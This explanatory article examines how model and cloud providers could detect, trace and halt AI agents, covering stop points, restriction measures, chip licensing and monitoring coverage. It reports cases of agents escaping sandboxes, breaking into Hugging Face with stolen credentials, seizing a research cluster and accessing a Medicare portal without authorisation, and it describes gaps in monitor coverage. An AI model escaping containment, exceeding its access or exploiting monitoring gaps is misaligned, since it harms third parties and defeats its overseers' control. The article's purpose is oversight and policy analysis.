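# Hosting providers' power to halt AI agents as a public safety instrument

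## What a hosted AI agent is and who hosts it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions with little human involvement at each step. It acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox, a file system or another company's service. An agent with the right access can cancel an order, for example, rather than just explain how to cancel it, as a chatbot without tools would. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, identifies three main types: agents that operate a web browser, chatbots with tools, and kits that firms use to build their own agents.

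Most agents depend on computers that their owners do not operate. A *hosting provider* is any company whose systems a deployed agent needs to run. The term covers *model providers*, which run the AI model and answer the agent's calls to it, and *cloud providers*, which rent out the servers that run the agent's program, the model or both. The hosting provider's customer is the *deployer*, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work. If a hosting provider stops serving an agent, the agent cannot continue operating as before. This dependence is the basis for the proposal to treat providers' power to watch, restrict or halt agents as an instrument of public safety.

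### One refund and the companies behind it

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent's program runs on a server that the shop rents from a cloud provider. The program stores two credentials, which are secret strings that serve as passwords between programs. One is for a model provider and the other is for a payment company.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The program sends the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of available tools to the model provider through an API (application programming interface), a connection meant for programs rather than people. The model provider runs its trained model on that text, a step known as *inference*, and returns more text, in this case a request to look up the order. The program, not the model, looks up the order and sends the result back in a second call. The reply to that call is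 a request to refund £35. The program presents its other credential to the payment company, which checks it and moves the money. A third call produces the wording of an apology.

The model provider can see the text that passes between an agent and the model, but it can't directly observe what the agent does. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, a paper by Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) on tracing agents to their owners, the provider receives each input, returns each output and links both to an account. It has no view of the agent's tools, the server the program runs on, or anything the deployer does to the text before sending it. The provider therefore learns that the £35 moved only if the shop's program mentions it in the next call. By default, OpenAI logs prompts and responses to check for abuse and keeps them for up to 30 days, but customers can apply for arrangements that keep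 their content out of those logs. The sales channel can also affect what the provider receives. Under March 2024 terms for customers who bought Claude models through Google's cloud, Anthropic received data such as the volume of a customer's use, but no prompts or outputs (Anthropic, 2024).

A cloud provider knows who its customer is and how large a machine they rent, but little about what the machine is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers, reports that providers hold customers' names, payment details and network addresses, and know which hardware each customer rents and for how long. Many also record power consumption and network traffic. They do not normally inspect customers' code or data, partly because they have promised not to. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, undertakes not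 to access customers' content except where it must to run the service or obey the law. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) assumes that whoever controls the cloud can read any memory the customer has not protected. It describes Omega, a system that uses special hardware to hide an agent, its model and its data from the cloud operator. If such systems were widely used, cloud providers would see even less, but they could still halt an agent, because Omega has no defence against an operator that refuses to run it.

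The payment company sees the refund itself, including its amount, its time and the credential that authorised it. In this case the credential can be traced directly to the shop, but often there is nothing similar to trace. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-checking agent that floods a website with requests. The site's owner can see the traffic but can't tell which account, or even which model provider, is responsible for it.

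The shop, the last of the four, wrote the instructions and chose the tools. It sees more than the other three, but not everything. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the people closest to an AI system's use best understand what they want from it but may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier, at the company that trained the model.

The power to stop the agent is just as divided. If the model provider refuses the shop's calls, the program stays on its server and keeps its payment credential, but it has nothing to choose its next action. If the cloud provider suspends the shop's account, the program halts, and so may the shop's website and order system if they run there too. If the payment company cancels the credential, the agent keeps reading messages and drafting replies but can no longer move money. These are three *stop points*, places in the chain from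 power supply to tools where someone can interrupt an agent. The shop can use all of them by shutting down its own program or withdrawing its own credentials, if it notices that something is wrong.

The companies have reserved these powers in their contracts, in broad terms:

- AWS may suspend any or all of its services immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that a customer's use poses a security risk to those services or to any third party. It may also end the contract to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", a phrase that reaches further than binding orders. For unlawful content there is a slower route, in which AWS gives the customer two business days to remove the material before stepping in.
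- Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to suspend access if there is a risk to its services or if a customer breaks its rules on use.
- OpenAI's *Usage Policies* reserve the right to withhold access where the company reasonably believes this necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else".

All of these clauses permit the company to act, but they do not oblige it to look for a dangerous agent or to act when it finds one. A stranger harmed by the agent is not a party to them.

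Real chains can be longer than the shop's. Bodea and colleagues describe a financial-compliance application in which one agent summarises sensitive employee data while a second fetches records for it. Both agents run in the cloud and depend on models hosted elsewhere, and the second also calls a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. One company can also fill more than one role. Amazon, Cloudflare, Databricks, Google and Microsoft sell platforms that run the agent's program for the customer, and Google also supplies its own models.

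Chains can also be shorter. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, which makes it an *open-weight model*. A deployer that runs such a model and the agent's program on its own hardware has no hosting provider. Deployers can also use open-weight models through a hosting provider. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve these models through an API, and Chocron and colleagues note that those calls pass through a vendor's account like any others.

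### Where the idea of using hosts came from

States have long enlisted private companies to apply rules to their own customers. Heim and colleagues cite airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding; telecommunications firms, which in some countries must keep records of customers' activity; and banks, which must identify their customers and help stop illicit flows of money. Cloud providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

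Banks' *know-your-customer checks*, which verify who a customer is before or while serving them, became the first template for AI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government require such checks from companies that supply computing power for advanced AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 adopted part of the idea by telling the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. The order is no longer in force, but the reasoning behind it still applies. Computing hardware is physical, so outsiders can detect, count and withhold it, and only a few companies supply it on the scale that the most capable models need.

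Heim and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general scheme with four roles for what they call compute providers. They judged how technically feasible each role was in 2024.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guards models, data and buildings against theft and attack | Good enough against opportunists, not against expert and well-funded attackers |
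| Record keeper | Keeps information on who its customers are and what hardware they use | High; providers already do this for billing and maintenance |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities, the type of work they run and the computing power it takes | Likely for identity and for very large jobs; not for the particular code or data |
| Enforcer | Slows, limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | High for a whole account; not yet possible for one particular model |

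The last row matters most for stopping agents. Cloud providers routinely close accounts, but they cannot reliably pick out one dangerous model among a customer's workloads, because that would mean looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues thought that further technical work might change this. They also described penalties short of a complete cut-off. A provider could turn off a single workload, reduce the computing power available to a customer, or impose a fine.

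The 2024 paper is as much about training as deployment. Much of it discusses how a cloud provider could tell that a customer was training a very large model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and whether the customer had notified the government. Such a scheme would never have brought the shop's one rented server to anyone's attention. It also would not have covered the company answering the agent's calls in its capacity as a model provider, because the paper's definition of a compute provider excludes services that only offer access to ready-made models, though a footnote allows that the four roles could help there too.

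*Visibility into AI Agents*, also from 2024, examined three measures: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of agents' activity. It also considered what hardware and software service providers could contribute to these measures. Ansari has since extended Heim and colleagues' argument to inference. The companies that allocate clusters of chips for training also serve inference requests, so the same duties to identify customers and keep records could in principle apply.

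Ansari acknowledges that nobody has worked out how this would run in practice. A customer training a huge model is large, identifiable and committed for a long time, whereas inference consists of many small requests, many of them generated by programs, and inspecting them intrudes much further on users' privacy. Accuracy is also likely to be a problem. Heim and colleagues report experiments in which software sorted AI workloads by type with 95% accuracy, but they warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a false alarm means a report to a regulator. Screening for dangerous agents is a different task, but it would involve far more cases and therefore many more opportunities for error.

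### Four questions for any power to stop

The issue became urgent in summer 2026. In June, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models from all customers. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Also in July, a member of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

*Kill switch* is the popular name for any means of halting an AI system quickly, but no single such device exists. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) objects to the phrase because it makes stopping sound like one mechanical act, when it depends just as much on rules about who acts and on what grounds. One of his examples is a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, and whose shirt tightened around his throat. The stop button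 was marked and anyone present was entitled to press it, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

Perez argues that any regime for stopping a system must answer four questions: what can be interrupted (technical affordances), who may interrupt it (interruption authority), what evidence suffices (epistemic triggers) and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing). Technical affordances include the method of stopping the system, the speed of the stop and the damage the stop itself may do. For agents, he distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which remove its permissions or its access to tools. Controls built into the chips are another option.

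Suppose the shop's agent starts refunding everyone who writes in. The cloud provider can stop the server, the model provider can stop the model calls, and the payment company can block the payment credential. Each company's contract covers only its own dealings with the shop and gives it no say over what the other two do. The payment company sees refunds jump, the model provider sees a run of polite and plausible messages, and the cloud provider probably sees nothing unusual. Then the shop explains that it has recalled a faulty kettle and that the refunds are correct. Somebody has to decide whether the shop's explanation outweighs the payment company's figures, and whether to keep the agent halted in the meantime. The AWS terms, for example, base the decision to suspend on what AWS itself "reasonably" determines.

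## Choosing where and how far to stop an agent

Whoever decides to halt the shop's refund agent must also choose where to stop it. Perez identifies six stop points, from the model down to the electricity supply, and shows that a stop at any one of them leaves something running. The table summarizes his account of each. The last column adds the bystanders a stop would affect, since who they are depends on what customers share at that point.

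| Stop point | Who usually controls it | What a stop there ends | What it leaves running | Who else it hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | New answers, and so new decisions | Instructions the model has already issued | Other agents on the same account, or all users if the block is general |
| Interfaces to tools | Deployer | The agent's use of one tool | The program and the model, which may retry or take another route | Other agents that share the credential |
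| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud provider | That copy of the program | The model, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere | Whatever else runs on the server, such as the shop's website |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | All answers from those servers | The program, with its outstanding tool calls | Every customer those servers answer |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | At present, only the supply of new chips | Chips already in use | Every buyer the restriction covers |
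| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Everything on the equipment | Anything the agent has set going in other systems | Every customer on that equipment, and investigators if the cut corrupts the logs |

Blocking the model's output and switching off the model's servers both stop the shop's agent from getting answers, but switching off servers can affect more customers. A model provider can refuse to generate text for one account while still serving everyone else. A server may handle many customers at once, so switching it off takes the model away from all of them.

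A partial stop can also fail without anyone trying to defeat it. Perez points out that when a program loses one tool, it may try again, use another tool or send the task through a different channel. An agent that can no longer use the shop's payment system might email the accounts department and ask for the refund. Stopping the server can fail in a similar way, because many firms set up their software to restart on another machine when one fails.

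None of the six stops undoes what an agent has already done, such as sending messages, placing orders or altering records. If the refund agent paid 300 customers before anyone noticed, then whichever company stops it, that does not recover the money.

Perez does not claim that his list is complete. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents communicated through a shared store of software components that OpenAI had meant them only to read. That channel was another stop point. Closing it would have stopped the agents from communicating that way but left each of them running.

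### Off-switches in the chips

Export controls let governments restrict who buys advanced processors, but they give nobody a way to turn off a chip already running in a data centre. Perez cites two designs that would provide one. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed "operating licenses", under which a security module would make the chip's operation depend on a licence key that someone must renew periodically. In 2025 James Petrie and Aarne described a similar scheme, in which the chip's built-in software would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

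Such a switch would work without the cooperation of the deployer or the cloud provider. It could also stop an open-weight model that someone runs on their own hardware. It would be a poor tool for stopping a single misbehaving agent, because withholding a chip's licence key would also stop other customers' agents on that chip. It could also be slow. If chips needed a new key every 30 days, a regulator that refused to renew one might wait up to 30 days for the chip to stop. A shorter period would reduce the wait, but every chip would then depend more heavily on a renewal service that could break down.

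As far as Perez's survey shows, both designs are still proposals, and he found no law in force that covers the chips. On 28 September 2026, Nvidia launched Sentry, which IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* classes as hardware-level protection. Sentry is meant to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries, rather than to license the chip.

### From slower service to withdrawal

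A provider also has to decide how far to restrict an agent. The idea of a range of responses for models already in use goes back to *Deployment corrections* (2023), in which O'Brien, Ee and Williams drew heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues. They wanted companies that offer highly capable models through an API to have a plan ready in case a model proved dangerous after release. Their 20 measures fall into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities, restrictions on uses, and shutdown. The framework does not cover openly published models, for which they consider most of the restrictions unenforceable.

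Companies can combine the measures on the list as the danger requires. The main ones can still be ranked roughly by severity, and the controls that providers describe in 2026 can be added to the ranking.

The mildest option is to slow the agent down. A provider can cap the number of prompts a customer sends in an hour, or the number of calls a model makes to outside systems. Such caps affect agents more than people, because even a simple refund took the shop's agent three model calls. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented case in which a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and agent programs that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become useful. Opposition forces then use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country, while a network of other agents seeks trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the limit for everyone except customers it has already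 approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services. It keeps the limit for several months while it identifies the culprits and adds other restrictions.

The same idea works for tools. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026), a member of Anthropic's staff, recommends replacing yes-or-no permissions with budgets that refill over time, and limiting the rate of every action that changes something. For example, the shop could let its agent refund £500 a day. At £35 a kettle, the agent could issue 14 refunds before a person had to look at the fifteenth. During a genuine recall, some customers would wait longer for their money. If the agent had gone wrong, the shop would have lost only £490. This makes a slowdown attractive while the evidence is still unclear. It does little against harm that takes only one action, such as deleting a database, and Malhotra would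 require a human for the riskiest actions.

A provider can also block specific model behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues list filters for dangerous outputs, such as apparent malware or the genomes of viruses, and limits on a model's freedom to set itself new goals. The rest of the service keeps running, but the protection depends on how well the filter works. In another of their hypothetical cases, users break through a company's filters faster than its staff can repair them. Training the model to behave differently may not solve this either. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that one common method steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. A block may also take time to spread through a large service. Perez notes that in its 2022 *Responsible AI Standard*, Microsoft tells developers to describe how they would turn a feature off and how long the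 change would take to reach every endpoint.

Withdrawing a tool or a credential goes further, because the agent loses a whole way of acting. O'Brien and colleagues treated this as a job for the company that develops the model. By 2026 cloud providers were offering the means to deployers:

- AWS has a service called AgentCore Identity that gives each agent its own identity in a central directory, even if the agent runs outside AWS. It keeps the agents' API keys and access tokens in a vault.
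- AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a set-up in which agents gain permissions through sustained reliability and lose them when their performance degrades. It is meant for teams that would otherwise choose between full access and read-only access.
- MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has developed a product called Agent Kill Switch. Despite the name, it targets the resources that an agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

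Credentials can also expire automatically, as Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommended to IT Brew. Cloud services already offer credentials with a time limit. An agent whose credential lasts an hour loses access within the hour unless a person or another program renews it. If nobody is paying attention, the agent stops, whereas with a permanent credential it would carry on.

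Providers' terms already allow them to suspend an account, and suspension cuts off everything the customer runs through it. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a provider can identify its paying customers more easily than the people who use those customers' applications, so it may have to cut off a whole application to stop one user.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told the company's annual conference in December 2026 that even Amazon's employees cannot access customer data on a server, according to PTI's *AI agents changing how we think of business, opening new possibilities*. This goes further than promising not to look at customers' content, because it means employees could not pick out one dangerous agent on a server by inspecting the data there.

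The most severe measure is to withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. O'Brien and colleagues describe several versions: pulling the model and perhaps its predecessors from the market, cutting power to the part of the data centre that hosts it, destroying it, and barring its return until independent reviewers approve. They warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications, which in some industries could lead to deaths. Microsoft could easily withdraw its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its Galactica model after three days, because few people had come to depend on either.

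Full withdrawal may still be justified if the provider can't separate safe use from dangerous use. The company with the failing filters considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts and keep using the model.

This order of severity holds only if each measure affects the same number of people. A cap on prompts for every customer may do more damage than closing one account. A rule requiring providers to use the mildest effective measure would therefore have to include a way to weigh a small loss for many customers against a total loss for one.

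Providers can apply most of these measures manually or automatically. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where a failure would spread quickly, and human decisions where monitoring has missed something or the case needs careful thought.

### One bad workflow out of forty

How narrow a stop can be depends heavily on how the deployer has set up its agents. Suppose a wholesaler runs 40 workflows, each with its own AI agent for a task such as checking invoices, answering questions about deliveries or reordering stock. All 40 agent programs run on one rented server and use the same API key, the credential that gives them access to the model provider's service. The stock agent starts repeatedly ordering the same pallet of kettles. By the time someone notices, it has placed 60 duplicate orders, and 20 more are queued on the server.

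| Measure | What it halts | What it breaks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the API key | Model calls from all 40 agents | 39 healthy workflows | The 20 queued orders, which need nothing more from the model |
| Suspend the stock agent's identity | That agent's use of any tool that checks the identity | Stock reordering | Any tool that accepts a shared password instead |
| Stop the server | All 40 programs and the queue | 39 healthy workflows and anything else on the server | Any copy of the program elsewhere, since the key still works |

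The model provider can revoke the key without the wholesaler's help, but the key identifies only the wholesaler and not the workflow. The provider could try to pick out the stock agent from the text of its prompts, which is slower and may go wrong. After the provider revokes the key, the wholesaler must get a new one and install it in 39 programs before business returns to normal.

Suspending one identity is the best of the three options, but it works only if the wholesaler has already given each agent a separate identity and the ordering system checks that identity for every order. The 20 queued orders then fail too. The agent may keep calling the model with the shared key, which wastes money but doesn't place any orders. If all 40 agents log in to the ordering system with one shared password, suspending the stock agent's directory entry won't stop its orders.

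Stopping the server holds back the 20 queued orders even if the wholesaler has prepared nothing. But if the server saved the queue to disk, those orders may go out as soon as it restarts, so someone has to clear them first. Whichever measure the wholesaler chooses, it will still have to cancel the 60 orders already placed with the supplier or take delivery of them.

As a middle course, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advised IT Brew's readers to list all their agents, divide them into smaller groups, and give each agent workload an identity whose access they can revoke. Even grouping alone would help, because with eight groups of five and a separate key for each, revoking one key would stop the stock agent and four healthy workflows instead of all 39.

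This matters to a public authority as well as to the wholesaler. If an official tells the model provider to cut off the stock agent at once, and all 40 agents share one key, the surest way to comply is to cut them all off.

### Garman's case for permissions first

Garman argues that this kind of preparation should come before any emergency shutdown. In an essay of 23 November 2026, he wrote that trust comes from engineering systems "so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them" (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*). He compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which "is there as a last resort" while drivers rely mainly on the ordinary brakes, the steering and the suspension. For agents, the equivalent of the ordinary brakes is a set of limits on what they may do. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman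 says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes his main rule: "At most, an agent should inherit the permissions of the human operating it". He added that in many cases it should have far fewer. He also wanted developers to stress-test these controls and monitor their models continuously.

The kettle orders are evidence for Garman's view, because a rule that let the stock agent order each product once a day would have prevented all 60 duplicates, and no stop could recall them. Separate identities and narrow permissions also reduce the need for a stop and make one less disruptive when it happens. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security helps businesses keep track of their agents, reached a similar view for a different reason. He told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today", and that firms should control their own agents and defend their systems against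 other people's.

AWS has a commercial interest in this argument. *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (Kelly, 2026) reports that governance and security were a key focus of the agent strategy Garman presented eight days later. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Greenlight, a service that AWS released in preview the same day. Customers write rules for their agents, and Greenlight uses automated reasoning, which proves or disproves statements by mathematical logic, to verify that the agents will follow them. AWS claims that a company then has to test each rule only once. But a proof covers only the rules that the customer wrote. If the wholesaler forgot to limit repeat orders, the stock agent could keep reordering kettles even though Greenlight had proved that it obeys every rule it has.

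Garman's main rule also allows a lot of activity. A purchasing manager with authority to order any product might place ten orders a day, while an agent with the same authority could place thousands in a morning without exceeding its permissions. Malhotra's budgets handle this better because they limit quantity and speed as well as the type of action.

Permissions can also be wrong, even at AWS. Several reports blamed two AWS outages in December 2025 on an AI coding tool that had permission to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*. Amazon called the outages "extremely limited": one affected a single service in parts of mainland China, and the other apparently affected nothing customers would see. The company has tended to attribute such incidents to access problems rather than AI. If that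 is right, it supports Garman's diagnosis, but it also shows that even a company with strong reasons to set permissions correctly may fail to do so. Isolation can fail too, as it did before the July attack on Hugging Face. Garman keeps the emergency brake for such cases, but his comparison makes braking an agent look too simple. A driver controls all of a car's brakes, while several companies control an agent's, and some of those brakes also stop other people's agents.

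His approach has a more serious limit as a basis for public rules, because it depends on a deployer who wants the agent to behave. A fraudster who rents a server and buys access to a model will give the agent every permission it can use, and will not buy Greenlight. That leaves the measures that model providers and cloud providers can impose on an unwilling customer, from capping prompts to closing the account, which work only if a provider finds out that the agent is dangerous.

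## Detecting a dangerous agent and tracing it in time

By the time anyone noticed the wholesaler's stock agent, it had placed 60 duplicate orders. No choice of stop point could have recalled them, but an earlier alarm might have prevented most of them. The delay between an agent's first harmful act and its last has four parts:

- *Detection* lasts until a person or a monitoring program raises an alarm.
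- *Tracing* lasts until whoever has the alarm knows which account the agent uses and which company hosts it.
- *Decision* lasts until someone with the authority to stop the agent orders a stop.
- *Execution* lasts until the agent actually stops.

The time to a stop is the sum of the four, so shortening one part achieves little if another takes days.

OpenAI has published limits for three of them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For execution, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, introduced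 in November 2026, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

These figures apply to the internal systems on which OpenAI trains and tests its models, not to its customers' agents. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI serves customers from separate, more centralised systems that already had their own means of taking down a model. The 35-second figure therefore doesn't show how fast OpenAI could halt the shop's refund agent.

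Even within OpenAI's own systems, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026 from an environment that the company had meant to seal off from the internet. The agent was trying to find out who wrote a blog post. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish article on OpenAI's report, gives the clock times of the incident.

| Part | OpenAI's internal limit | What happened on 20 September |
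|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes from the monitor's first suspicion to the alert | 12 minutes (09:50 to 10:02) |
| Tracing | None stated | No separate step, because the agent was OpenAI's own |
| Decision | 30 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes, including execution (10:02 to 12:34) |
| Execution | 35 seconds, since November | Included in the line above |

A reviewer acknowledged the alert at 10:05, so nobody overlooked it. Under the 30-minute rule the pause was due at 10:32, but it came two hours late. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, this was because the automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen and staff were confused about whether the run should stop, until someone ended it by hand. The consequences seem to have been slight, since the agent put only 18 more questions to the chatbot, but a more harmful agent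 would have had the same two hours.

If all of OpenAI's limits held, a stop would take about an hour, and execution would take 35 seconds, or 1% of that time. The company is working to cut execution time to zero. This would hardly change the total while people make the decision, but it would matter if a program made it. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

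### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI took days to connect its agents with the July attack on Hugging Face, even though it had no outside customer to identify. It had trained the model, put the agents to work and run the test from which they escaped. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the contact on 17 July, which comes from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

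| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal software store |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI rebuilds the store |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
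| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flags unusual activity, and staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. The agents were using real Hugging Face users' login details, so tracing those accounts would have led to people who had nothing to do with the attack. Hugging Face could defend its own servers but could not ask the agents' host to halt them. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and gained full control of a research cluster.

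For OpenAI, detection took most of the time. The alert came eight days after the first break-in, and the discovery that the two incidents were the same came one day after the alert. On 17 July the two companies were already in contact about the intrusion, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents had caused it.

Some of the evidence had been available since May, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know how significant the earlier messages between agents were. A technical monitor would not have solved this problem, because people had already seen the behaviour and had not passed on what it meant.

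OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its new monitors. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the real breach of Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result, and a system redesigned after an incident can detect that incident more easily than a new one. The September alert is better evidence of quick detection because it happened during a live run. Outsiders can do little to test either claim, since OpenAI did not provide the logs Congress had requested, according to The Next Web.

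### The Australian Medicare case

The second case took longer, although it seems to have done less damage. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gives three dates:

- **18 June 2026:** An OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened public files and some private ones.
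- **11 August:** OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing its models' past activity.
- **10 September:** OpenAI told the Australian government.

Detection took 54 days, and the government learned of it 30 days later. Australian authorities said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data and that the portal did not handle medical records or individual payments.

A faster off-switch would not have helped here, because nobody knew there was an agent to stop. The four-part sum excludes the 30 days between discovery and notice, but that delay matters to the victim, who cannot close a weakness or check for other intruders without knowing about the first. Whether the law should set a deadline for notice is a question for incident-reporting rules.

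There may be many more cases like this one. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and that OpenAI's review will take months.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the agent was working for people who intended the harm, whereas OpenAI's agents had strayed from what the company wanted. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

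Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. This is the clearest example of a model provider finding dangerous customers through its own traffic and cutting them off. Anthropic had an advantage over Hugging Face because every call to the model came through an account it could close.

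Ten days is still a long time for an agent that, according to Anthropic, often made several requests a second. Some of that delay is hard to avoid, because closing the first suspicious account may warn the people behind the others, but waiting to find them all lets the intrusions continue. As a compromise, Anthropic banned accounts as it went along.

The case is weaker evidence on detection. Anthropic's public summary does not give the campaign's start date, so outsiders cannot calculate from it how long the agents ran unnoticed. The summary also comes from the company that sold the service. Banning an account also does not stop the people who used it from opening another.

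### What the monitors cover

AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that in March 2026 a monitor was reviewing tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents, and that less than 0.1% of agent activity went unmonitored. Diario TI reports that when agents broke out during cybersecurity tests that summer, the monitors for this kind of behaviour were not running on those tests. Both reports can be true because the March figure covered coding agents and not the cybersecurity tests. A public rule requiring "99.9% coverage" would therefore need to specify which agent activity counts towards the total.

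OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its most advanced models and the main training runs. Since the attack, it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it extended the requirement in August to all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored inference, so a provider competing on price would have a clear reason to monitor less.

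OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal settings that use tools. That leaves some customers' agents unmonitored, and the wording does not indicate how many.

How quickly a monitor can detect a dangerous agent also depends on how often it checks the agent's work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that for major training runs and internal coding agents, an AI reviewer reads the work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. Because a turn can contain many actions, these checks may be far apart. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, but an agent could still do damage for up to half an hour before the next check.

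OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a related service that the company offers to API customers. The service checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. It reviews the agent's reasoning and actions as the agent works but does not approve each action in advance, so a harmful step may already have happened when the service flags it.

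Whether OpenAI can then stop the agent automatically depends partly on how the customer's program keeps track of a conversation. Some methods let the monitoring system identify the next call as part of the same conversation and refuse it. Two shops with identical refund agents could therefore get different protection because their programmers chose different tracking methods.

OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* explains how the owner of an eligible workspace can also subscribe to safety alerts. If alerted, the shop could confirm within minutes whether the sudden run of refunds is genuine, because it knows that it has recalled a faulty kettle and OpenAI doesn't.

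That does not work for an agent that faithfully serves a criminal. OpenAI says that a flag from this service does not establish that the user broke any policy. To find the group in the 2025 espionage campaign, a provider has to look for harmful purposes as well as misunderstood instructions, and can't leave the response to the customer.

### Ten dangerous sessions in ten million

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if dangerous agents are rare. In an example with made-up numbers, a provider handles 10 million agent sessions a day, 10 of them dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

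| | Sessions a day | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

Only 9 of roughly 10,009 alarms are true, or about one in 1,100. Catching all 10 dangerous sessions would barely improve this ratio, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless sessions, which outnumber dangerous ones a million to one. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 1.1 million.

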